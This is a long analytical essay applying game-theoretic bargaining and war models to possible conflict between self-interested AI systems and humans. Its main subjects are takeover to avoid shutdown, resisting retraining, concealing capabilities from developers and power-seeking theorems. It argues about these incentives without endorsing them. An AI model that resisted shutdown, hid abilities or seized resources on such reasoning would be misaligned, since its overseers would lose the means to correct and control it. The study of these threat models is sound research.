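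Each farmer does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten. Neither carries out the threat, so the river keeps flowing, the road stays open, and an observer sees only two neighbours signing a contract. Because the downstream farmer can close the road, she again earns more than the 50 she would earn if her neighbour did not exist. In Nash's theory, then, how well a weak party does depends on how much harm it can do relative to what it would lose by doing it, even if it could never win a fight.

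In Nash's game, neither player can withdraw a threat once talks have failed. Outside the game, someone who threatens to do something that would also hurt them has to convince the other side that they would do it. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make a threat sincerely and then change their minds. Power can remove this difficulty by making a threat beneficial to carry out, and therefore easy to believe.

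The strong seeker is in this position. It expects 96.6 from seizing the holder's computing time, so it would clearly attack if it got nothing by negotiating. The holder values the computing time at 10 and has a 1 per cent chance of keeping it in a fight, so fighting is worth 0.1 to the holder. If they split equally what they save by not fighting, the price is 1.75, compared with the 30 the seeker paid when it was weak. The peaceful sale leaves both sides better off than a fight would, but the holder is still 8.25 worse off than if the seeker did not exist.

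Abreu and Pearce give a reason to expect something like Nash's result when two parties deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, the players act in every period while they negotiate, and can sign a binding contract at any time. Each player has a small chance of being stubborn, which means following a fixed rule whatever happens. A rational player can then secure almost all of its Nash payoff by imitating a stubborn player that demands its Nash share, refuses anything less, and carries out its Nash threat until the other side gives in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, the division approaches the one Nash predicted. If neither player could be stubborn, a folk theorem would apply and many divisions would be possible. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), they add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem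 in repeated games than in Nash's single encounter.

Both models assume that something will enforce the contract, which is least plausible when one side is overwhelmingly strong. If no court or ally could hold the seeker to its agreement, the holder might hand over what it promised and then face a new demand.

### Buchanan's natural distribution

The economist James Buchanan made the outcome of conflict the starting point of a social contract. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines people living without law who divide their effort between producing goods, taking them from others and defending what they have. They reach a point where nobody can gain by dividing their own effort differently, and Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution". Since everyone is still putting effort into attack and defence, they can all gain by agreeing to disarm.

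Tullock's formula can be used to calculate the terms of such an agreement. Suppose the seeker and the holder contest something worth 100 to each of them, *m* is 1, and each unit of the seeker's effort counts as three of the holder's. In equilibrium each spends 18.75. The seeker's expected winnings are 75, or 56.25 after subtracting that effort, and the holder's are 25, or 6.25 after subtracting it. Not fighting would save them 37.5 in total, and splitting this equally would leave the seeker with 75 and the holder with 25.

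Both sides have good reason to sign the agreement, which preserves the seeker's advantage without fighting. Buchanan accepted that where power is very unequal, the contract might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for keeping a little more than they otherwise would. For agents that care only about their own goals, this starting point is more realistic than Gauthier's proviso, which they have no reason to accept while they gain from coercion.

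But the terms last only as long as the balance of power behind them. If each unit of the seeker's effort came to count as thirty, the same calculation would give the seeker about 97 and the holder about 3. The seeker would then do better by fighting than by keeping its 75, so it would have reason to demand a new contract.

### Uncertainty, resistance and outsiders

The argument from power can hold even when victory is uncertain. In the raiding game with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose that a failed attempt to remove the holder starts a permanent conflict in which the seeker earns 1 a month. The attempt is worth 41 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, while refraining is worth 30, so attempting removal is better when the chance of success exceeds about 65 per cent. If failure destroyed the seeker and left it with nothing, the chance would have to exceed about 73 per cent.

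The chance of success is harder to know. A seeker that puts it at 90 per cent will attack, but if the true figure is 50 per cent, the attack is worth only 25.5. Gyges could safely test his ring before using it, but a surprise attack is difficult to test because a test may warn the victim. Hume gives an example of how power can mislead people. He says the superiority of Europeans over the people they colonised "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the position of the humans among his defenceless creatures, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

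Victory also has running costs. Under Tullock's formula, a side that puts in no effort loses everything, however little its opponent puts in. Hirshleifer considered this unrealistic, because the winner usually has to find the spoils and extract them, even from someone who does not resist. He proposed another formula, in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio:

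p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a))),

where *k* measures how much the difference counts. He thought that this suited conflicts in which the losers have places to hide, information is imperfect, and the winner gets tired or distracted. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400, the other values it at 100, and *k* is 0.04. The first side spends about 66 and the second gives up without spending anything, but the second still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize.

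In another of Hirshleifer's examples, both sides value the prize at 100. Neither has reason to put any effort into fighting, and each gets 50. Under Tullock's formula this peace would not last, because the slightest effort against an undefended opponent would win everything. Under Hirshleifer's formula, a small effort wins only slightly more than no effort, and the gain is too small to justify it. Hiding places and poor information can therefore protect the weak by making an attack not worth the effort, as well as by leaving them something after a defeat.

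Running costs could change the seeker's decision in the raiding game. If guarding the captured machines and finding hidden ones costs 1.5 a month, the seeker's monthly income after removing the holder falls from 4 to 2.5. A seeker with a discount factor of at least 0.8 then does better to refrain.

Coercing the holder into running the machines takes even more resources, because the seeker has to watch for a holder that can work slowly, hide what it produces or sabotage the equipment. Removing the holder would end the sabotage, but the seeker would lose the holder's skills. The argument from power is therefore strongest when the seeker wants something it can take and use by itself, such as land or machines, and weaker when it needs other agents to keep working well.

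Outsiders may also react to an attack. If the seeker lost more than 1 a month in trade by attacking the holder, it would again earn less than the 3 it gets in peace. Levine and Modica (2011), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, model societies that compete through conflict and find a tendency towards a single dominant power when outsiders have little influence. In a simple example, they also find that the dominant states are inefficiently extractive, with very high taxes, high pay for officials and low welfare. Overwhelming power thus removes the check that outsiders provide, but the powerful may still use what they control inefficiently.

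When the dominant party is a group, its members must also stay united. Hume observes that men, "when united", are strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women's charm and persuasiveness commonly enable them to "break the confederacy" and share in men's rights. Whether or not he is right about the cause, a group strong enough to dominate another can lose control if some of its members have separate interests. A single powerful agent would avoid this weakness only if it did not depend on helpers.

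### Having the power and having a reason

An agent that can take something without punishment still needs a reason to take it. In Hirshleifer's model, a contestant's profit is the value of the prize multiplied by the contestant's success, minus its effort. Greater power increases success or reduces the effort needed, but if the prize is worth nothing to the contestant, its best choice is to make no effort, however strong it is. Most adults could take a small child's drawings but never consider it, because they have no use for them.

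Even a useful prize may not be worth taking if the agent cares about the victim. Glaucon assumes that the just man secretly wants what the unjust man wants and that only fear holds him back. A man who cared whether the king lived would still have a reason not to kill him, even after finding the ring. An agent would likewise have reason not to seize the computing time if it weighed the holder's interests equally with its own or acted on Gewirth's principle.

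The seeker is different, because it wants the computing time and does not care what happens to the holder. Once it is strong enough, it has no prudential reason to respect the holder's wishes, unless it needs the holder later or somebody else will intervene. But if the holder recognises how weak its position is, the seeker does better by demanding a sale than by attacking, because a forced sale at 1.75 is worth 98.25 to it and seizing the computing time is worth 96.6.

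## Why rational agents fight when a bargain would cost less

Both the strong seeker and the holder do better with a forced sale of the computing time than with a fight. A similar bargain is possible in most wars, because fighting uses up or destroys some of what the two sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states that understand this still go to war.

Fearon argues that several familiar explanations for war don't show why states fight instead of bargaining. There is no world government to stop states from fighting, and a state may well expect to gain more from a war than it loses. But even then, there could be a bargain that both sides prefer to war. A good explanation has to show what prevents them from finding that bargain or keeping to it.

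In Fearon's model, sides A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ. A therefore expects *p* − *c*ᴀ from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*ʙ. Both prefer peace if A's share *x* satisfies

p − cᴀ < x < p + cʙ.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both prefer any agreement that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of these two losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

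The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize in any proportion. Fearon considers three reasons they might still fight: they have private information and reasons to bluff, they cannot commit to a deal, or they cannot divide the prize.

### Private information and bluffing

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and each expects to lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, A will demand at least 0.6 of the prize and B at least 0.5, which is more than there is to share. But two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so at least one must know something the other doesn't.

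They can also fight when they agree about who would win. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what a war would cost B. There is a 70 per cent chance that the cost is 0.25, in which case B would let A have up to 0.95, and a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.1, in which case B would let A have only 0.8. If A demands 0.8, it is sure to get it. If it demands 0.95, it expects

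0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845.

A rational A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

A can't find out what a war would cost B by asking, because B would claim a low cost whether or not it was true. A demands less from an opponent that is willing to fight. Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Germany's leaders had little reason to believe the warning, since the Russian minister would have said the same if he were bluffing.

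B can make its warning more credible by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army. But the actions that best distinguish resolve from bluffing often create a real risk of war.

Sometimes a side cannot reveal its strength without weakening itself. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia might have offered more if it had known this too. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

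### Goods that nobody can divide

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should rule Spain. Fearon accepts that indivisible goods could explain war in principle, but doubts that they often do, because the side that gives way can usually get money or a concession on another issue. He also notes that Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

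Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. In the example above, A and B could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with a 0.7 chance for A and a 0.3 chance for B. The draw is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while war is worth only 0.6 and 0.2. But if B loses the draw, it can either accept the result and get nothing or fight for an expected 0.2, so it has reason to break the agreement. Peace fails because neither side can commit to accepting the result.

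### When neither side can keep its promise

Fearon illustrates one kind of commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because a dead opponent can't retaliate, as in the raiding game where one raid could remove the holder permanently.

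An advantage from attacking first can make every agreement unstable. Suppose A wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A then expects 0.75 from attacking first, and B expects 0.35. These total more than 1, so no division gives both sides that much, even though peace would save them the cost of fighting. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages rarely cause war by themselves, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. More often, these advantages narrow the bargaining range and make the other problems harder to solve.

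The balance of power can also change while the agreement is in force. Suppose two sides share something that produces 1 in each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stream is worth 10. Each side loses 0.5 by fighting, and the winner takes the stream. The weaker side has a 0.3 probability of winning if it fights now, but only 0.05 from the next period onwards.

If the weaker side fights now, it expects

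0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5.

If it waits, the stronger side can let it have everything produced in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period, though, the stronger side could get 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 = 9 by fighting, so it will not settle for less than 9 of the 10. The weaker side can then expect at most 1, which is worth 0.9 now. The most that the stronger side can credibly promise is therefore

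1 + 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 1.9.

This estimate of what the weaker side would get by waiting is generous, but it is still less than 2.5, so the weaker side fights. In Fearon's version, waiting would be worth only 1, because the stronger side makes all the demands and would leave the weaker side nothing after the first period.

War gives the stronger side 6.5 and the weaker side 2.5, wasting 1 of the 10 available. If the stronger side could bind itself to hand over 0.3 in every period, it would get 7 and the weaker side 3. Both sides know this and neither has misjudged the other, but the weaker side also knows that the stronger one will stop handing over the 0.3 once it no longer has to. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack by its rival.

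The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the weaker side's chance fell only to 0.12, the stronger side could credibly promise about 2.53, which is just enough to prevent war. If that chance then fell to 0.05 in the next period, the weaker side would still have no reason to fight. Under Powell's general condition, war breaks out when one side's power, measured by what it could get by fighting, rises in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

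The disputed prize may itself be a source of power, as computing time is for an AI. Each concession then makes the next demand harder to refuse. An earlier model of Fearon's shows that the weaker side still need not fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly. Powell finds that war is certain between patient sides if a concession causes a large enough jump in the chance of winning. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump has to be at least 0.25. On this account, giving an AI slightly more computing power is less dangerous than giving it enough to take it past some threshold.

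### War between humans and AI

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger systems because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows, and when the gap is large enough, no theory of war is needed to explain why it fights. The AI systems need not form a state, since they could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign. Goldstein argues that three causes of war are especially likely between humans and AI.

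His first cause is disagreement about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, humans and AIs have never fought a war, and AIs may analyse evidence differently from humans. If an AI put its chance of winning at 99 per cent and humans put theirs at 50 per cent, no agreement would satisfy both unless war would destroy almost half of what they were fighting over.

Not all of this is private information in Fearon's sense. If nobody, including the AI, can measure the AI's capabilities, neither side has a secret to reveal. If the two sides interpret the same evidence differently, Fearon would call at least one of them imperfectly rational. Goldstein's point can still apply, since real humans and AI systems are imperfectly rational. An AI that knows about an ability its developers have missed is closer to Fearon's case, and to Japan's in 1904. The AI might get a better deal by revealing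 the ability, but its developers could then remove that ability.

The second cause, a rapid shift in power, is the strongest part of Goldstein's argument. AI capabilities grow as developers add data and computing power. They may also jump suddenly, or accelerate if AI systems improve themselves. Humans would then be in the position of the weaker side in Powell's example, with reason to act while they still can. An AI could be in that position too. If it expects its developers to retrain or replace it next month, it expects to lose power and may have reason to resist now.

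The third cause is a lack of focal points, obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. Human armies can agree to spare cities or stop at a river, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it may have no matching limit to accept. This is a good reason to expect a war between humans and AI to be unusually destructive, but a weaker reason to expect one to start. In Fearon's model, the more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of bargains both sides would prefer to fighting.

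Each side may also be divided internally. Powell describes a ruling faction that would rather fight than accept a deal, because winning a war would help it stay in power. The country as a whole would do better with the deal, but the other factions cannot credibly promise to compensate the ruling faction for what it would lose. A government or company that controlled humanity's response to an AI might have a similar reason to fight.

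Goldstein writes in an online introduction to the paper that an exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai, two writers on AI, partly inspired it. Barnett draws the opposite lesson from Fearon's work. He argues that simple economic models already assume people have entirely different goals, yet predict trade more often than war. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, and had about as much power as a human, would risk imprisonment or deactivation if it stole. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it could get more paperclips by buying them.

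Barnett is right that different goals are not enough to cause war. Every example in this section needed a further condition, such as a secret, a first-strike advantage or a shift in power. But Goldstein can accept this, because he argues that such conditions are likely to be present. They disagree instead about how often AI systems and humans will be able to trust each other's information and promises.

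A bargain that avoids war can still have bad terms for one side, as the forced sale of the computing time showed. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 1 per cent of what is in dispute by fighting, humans could get at most 2 per cent of it in a bargain. Some attacks are also profitable only if they are secret. An AI that could profit by quietly sabotaging a competitor might be unable to sell a promise not to do it, because revealing the plan would let others prevent it.

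### The confrontation question

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would take control from humans. In the model, a working AI earns 1 per period, and humans shut it down permanently with probability *p* each period. The AI can instead take over, losing *C* and one period's earnings, and nobody can shut it down after that. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is worth 1 / (1 − δ(1 − *p*)) and taking over is worth δ / (1 − δ) − *C*.

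If the discount factor δ is 0.99 and humans shut the AI down with a probability of 1 per cent in each period, cooperating is worth about 50.25 to the AI and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the cost of takeover. The AI therefore takes over if *C* is below about 48.75. If δ is 0.9 and the probability of shutdown is 10 per cent, it takes over only if *C* is below about 3.74.

Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and pre-empting it by shutting it down. The table lists the humans' payoff before the AI's.

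| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | High, high | Very low, value of taking over |
| **Humans pre-empt** | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

He concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by taking over. If it would gain or break even, humans will expect an attack and try to shut the AI down first. The AI will expect this and fight.

The model's main weakness is that the AI faces the same chance of shutdown even when humans trust it. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, cooperating would be worth 100 and taking over only 99 − *C*, so the AI would always cooperate. Taking over gives it no new resources in this model, only safety from shutdown. The conflict is therefore a commitment problem, and a credible promise from humans not to shut down an AI they trust would solve it.

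Such a promise would have to be very strong. If taking over reduced the AI's payoff by only 1, humans would have to cut the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent per period. Humans who are unsure of an AI's goals have good reason to refuse, because the ability to shut it down may be their main protection. Saklakov's model does not include this or any other bargain, so it cannot show that bargaining would fail.

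The model also assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown and *C* were 1, the AI in the first example would need about a 52 per cent chance of success before trying. Humans could then deter a takeover by keeping its chance of success below that level, even if they could not change the AI's goals.

The payoffs do not fully support the conclusion either. Saklakov calls pre-empting the humans' "dominant strategy", or best choice whatever the AI does, when the AI would gain by taking over. But in the table, humans get a higher payoff from trusting an AI that cooperates. The AI would fight humans who pre-empt only if its "low" payoff from doing so is above the 0 it gets from shutdown. If that payoff is below 0, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because humans would rather trust an AI that isn't going to fight, and the AI would rather attack humans who trust it.

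In that case, each side does best by being unpredictable. Suppose humans value peace at 10, shutting down a peaceful AI at 4, a fight they start at −2 and a takeover at −20. The AI values peace at 50, a takeover at 98, shutdown at 0 and a fight against prepared humans at −12. In equilibrium, humans pre-empt 80 per cent of the time and the AI fights 25 per cent of the time. The two sides live in peace only 15 per cent of the time. Saklakov is therefore right to be pessimistic, but open conflict is not certain.

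His result for a safer AI also needs qualifying. If the AI would lose by taking over but would rather fight than accept shutdown, the table has two equilibria: one in which both sides keep the peace and one in which both attack. Even an AI that prefers peace could therefore end up fighting humans who doubt that it does.

### Making promises credible

Goldstein's proposals match his three causes. He suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully and building AI systems that analyse information as humans do, so that humans and AI systems are more likely to agree about who would win. He also suggests capping increases in capability, and perhaps giving AI systems territory, so that they have something comparable to protect.

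Better information does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain made growing concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As it became more certain, it became less willing to satisfy him. Measurement could similarly convince humans that an AI will soon be too strong to control. A cap deals with this problem directly. In the shared stream example, it would prevent war by keeping the weaker side's chance of winning at 0.12 or above. The rising side may even have reason to accept a cap because, as Fearon notes, a state can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength.

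Software can also make promises credible, because one program can read another. Suppose the seeker and the holder play the raiding game only once, and each must submit a program to choose for it. Both submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, refrain; otherwise, raid." Each then gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program raids, and the player that switched gets at most 1. Restraint is therefore rational even in a single encounter. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

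This program is fragile, since it would raid if the other's code had one extra space. More flexible programs could try to predict what the other will do, but if each works by simulating the other, the simulations may never end. An AI would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running, and that it would not rewrite the code later. Modern AI systems are harder to check than this short program, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Humans have no source code to show in return. As in repeated games, the method can also support unfair arrangements, because a program can be written to raid unless the other hands over tribute.

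Institutions can enforce promises that the parties cannot enforce themselves. A court that could make the stronger side hand over 0.3 in every period would prevent the war in Powell's example. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, and he and Peter Salib have separately proposed giving them legal rights. But if the AI will be able to ignore the court next year, the court's guarantee is no more credible than the AI's own promise.

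Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage that threats can do. Suppose an agent fears a threat to wipe its records. It could modify itself to care about a meaningless file and respond to threats against the file exactly as it would to threats against its records. If the file is slightly easier to attack, a threatener will target the file instead, since it can extract just as much by doing so. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the records survive.

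The threatener has to believe that the holder really has the surrogate goal, and the goal has to be the right strength. The threatener will go back to threatening the records if the holder cares too little about the file, but caring too much will attract more threats. The holder still has to choose between giving in and refusing. A surrogate goal would not help against a seeker that just wants the computing time, or a declining side that wants to fight before it becomes weaker, because neither attacks to carry out a threat.

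The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict. In the first example, A and B could agree on any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8. If A commits first to accepting no less than 0.79, B does best to take the remaining 0.21, because war would give it only 0.2. If B commits first to keeping at least 0.39, A does best to accept 0.61. Each therefore has reason to commit before the other. If both commit before hearing from each other, their demands add up to 1.18, and they fight although both would have preferred almost any share in that range. Researchers call this a commitment race. Such races are especially worrying for AI systems, which could commit very quickly, before thinking through the consequences.

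In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model of AI bargaining, agents can make partial commitments early, such as a commitment to follow a particular decision theory, and delay full ones until they have learned more. For example, an agent could commit to accepting whatever division a neutral procedure recommends and leave the choice of procedure for later. That would reduce the risk of incompatible demands, but only if the other agent had not already committed to a fixed share.

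## Whether an AI that wants resources has reason to take them by force

Bargaining models assume that each side wants something the other has. For AI, this assumption rests on the argument that almost any goal gives an advanced agent a reason to want resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's opening example, a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro writes that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and seek resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

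Bostrom is more careful in his instrumental convergence thesis, claiming only that many intelligent agents are likely to value the same means. The means he lists include survival, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent wants. An AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check and recheck that it had made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would keep going as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

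People own most of the resources an AI could use, and they can switch it off. Bostrom writes that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". In many situations, his pi-calculating AI would therefore have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats if it could.

However, if an owner is willing to sell, the AI can buy the resources. The case for force therefore also requires that taking resources leaves the AI better off than buying them or doing without. Bostrom allows that this may be false for an agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or that competes with others about as powerful as itself.

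### A model in which taking is cheap

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the AI assigns some of its resources to each region, and these determine what it can do there. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. The AI chooses the plan with the highest total value,

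U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i* and *U*ᵢ is the value that the AI places on that state. It is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there. The seeker, for example, might be indifferent to the building that houses the holder's machines.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares base their argument on the "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. They prove that if an AI is indifferent to a region, it can add a cheap lunch there to its plan without making the plan worse, provided the lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves idle. If the new resources would also make a better plan possible elsewhere, the AI has a reason to take them. In this model, powerful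 agents leave humans alone only if they value the state of the places where humans live, and perhaps not even then.

The model also allows for trade, but an AI will trade and cooperate only while it gains more that way than by taking the resources "by force or other means". This is true of any agent that maximises value, so it does not show which method gains more. The theorem covers cases where taking resources uses up few of the AI's own, but the model does not derive that amount from anything about the people who live in the region. The AI is the only agent in the model, and each of its actions has a fixed result, so the model leaves out bargaining, alliances against the AI, and attacks that fail by chance.

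Seizing the computing time took a lot of resources and was risky for the weak seeker, but it took few resources and carried little risk for the strong one. The theorem therefore supports the claim that powerful agents take what they can get with almost no resources or risk, but it does not show that an AI will be able to do so.

### What the theorem about options proves

The best-known theorem on the subject is about options. Alexander Turner and colleagues published it in 2021, and the philosopher David Thorstad sets it out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. They consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Its power in a state *s* is roughly how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

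Power(s) = ((1 − δ) / δ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted by δ. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible goals, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can remain in state A or move between A and B. The rewards for shutdown, A and B are 1, 2 and 3 in one of six possible orders, and nobody knows which. For a very patient agent, shutting down is best in the two orders where shutdown's reward is 3, and staying on is best in the other four. By the formula, its power is 2 if it shuts down and about 2.67 if it stays on. If we add more states that the agent can reach only by staying on, shutdown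 is best in a smaller share of the orders.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an agent can take either of two actions, and everything it could do after the first matches something it could do after the second once the states are relabelled. Then, however patient the agent is, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the second action, which leaves more options open, as favour the first. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that never changes, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

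The theorem does not involve taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they do not prove this. An agent that wants to avoid shutdown might fight the people who control the switch, but it might also persuade them or make itself too useful to turn off. The "power" in the formula is also not power over people. Thorstad points out that an agent whose only goal is to save whales would also want to be in a good position to save them.

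His sharpest objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely among a vast number of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. Because Dreamland contains more states than the rest of the environment, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. If that is a good prediction, engineers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the different ways of counting sheep are much alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including how it will respond to shutdown.

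This objection succeeds against predictions that rely on counting states, but an AI can still have a reason to avoid shutdown because of what its goal requires. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, would do badly both in Dreamland and if it were off, because in either case it would stop calculating.

### How far an agent would go

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI often run together:

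- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically.

Someone can accept that money would help them achieve many of their goals and still not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Many people seek some power, but very few seek power over the whole world. Anyone arguing that AI systems would cause a catastrophe therefore has to show both that the systems would want power and that they would care too little about the harm of taking it to hold back.

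The usual argument is that developers will accidentally give AI the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals are not enough to make an AI disempower humanity. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow humanity to get more. To do that, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or have some other goal it could advance enough to outweigh that harm.

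In the second possibility, an agent's behaviour depends on its opportunities as well as its values. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each new data centre as a gain of 1. It would not take over the world for 100 data centres, but it would for 10,000. Developers who tested it when it could gain only 100 would see it act with restraint. An AI can therefore care about people to some extent and still be dangerous when it has enough to gain.

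Thorstad doubts that such severe misalignment is likely. Researchers have many examples of training that went wrong, but mostly in simple systems. One agent, rewarded when it could see few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research, a scenario he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

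This exchange is weak evidence about advanced agents. GPT-4o is an old model, and it was only answering a question, with no laboratory to run and nothing to gain. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wished to disempower humanity is unlikely to say so, and it would have given the same answer. The exchange still counts against the older picture of an AI that takes every instruction literally because it cannot tell what people mean.

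Thorstad also objects to inferring what an agent probably wants from what it would want if its values were rearranged. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Someone could list many other crimes he might commit against her, and most rearrangements of his values would make him prefer one of them, but a longer list does not make him more likely to commit a crime. He is right that training does not instil goals at random, so a theorem about rearranged rewards gives no probability that a trained AI will seek power. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably training gives AI systems good values, which the theorem does not cover.

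As Thorstad says, the claim about catastrophic power-seeking remains unproved. But even if it is true of only a few agents, one that is sufficiently powerful could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goals

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has asked what an agent would probably do if its desires were chosen at random. According to Clark and Thorstad, he finds that instrumental convergence is weaker than its defenders suggest. Random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to preserve those desires, and to make choices that leave it more options later. But Gallow finds at most a 50% chance that it will act to promote its own survival. He also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

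Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including those it can only make more or less likely. If one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose it, and will accept some risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending the range this way, because they help with almost anything.

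Tarsney thinks that survival usually increases power too. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, and it usually has other options that a destroyed agent lacks. This requires some idealisation, because an agent that wanted not to exist could not achieve that by surviving and staying idle. But for an agent whose goal concerns only the outside world, Tarsney's reasoning seems more useful than Gallow's even odds.

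Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict how agents with unknown goals will resolve all of them. He constructs a choice between two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, it looks like this:

- **Ruling out:** the agent eliminates any one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- **Promoting:** the agent makes any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

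An agent that would be content with every outcome except one has an expected utility of 1 if it can rule out an outcome and about 0.92 if it can promote one. For an agent that would be content with only one outcome, the figures are about 0.11 and 0.25. Which kind of control gives an agent more power therefore depends on what it wants. Similarly, if seizing the computing time would give the resource-seeking AI more machines but fewer trading partners, we would need to know what it wants to do with the machines to predict its choice.

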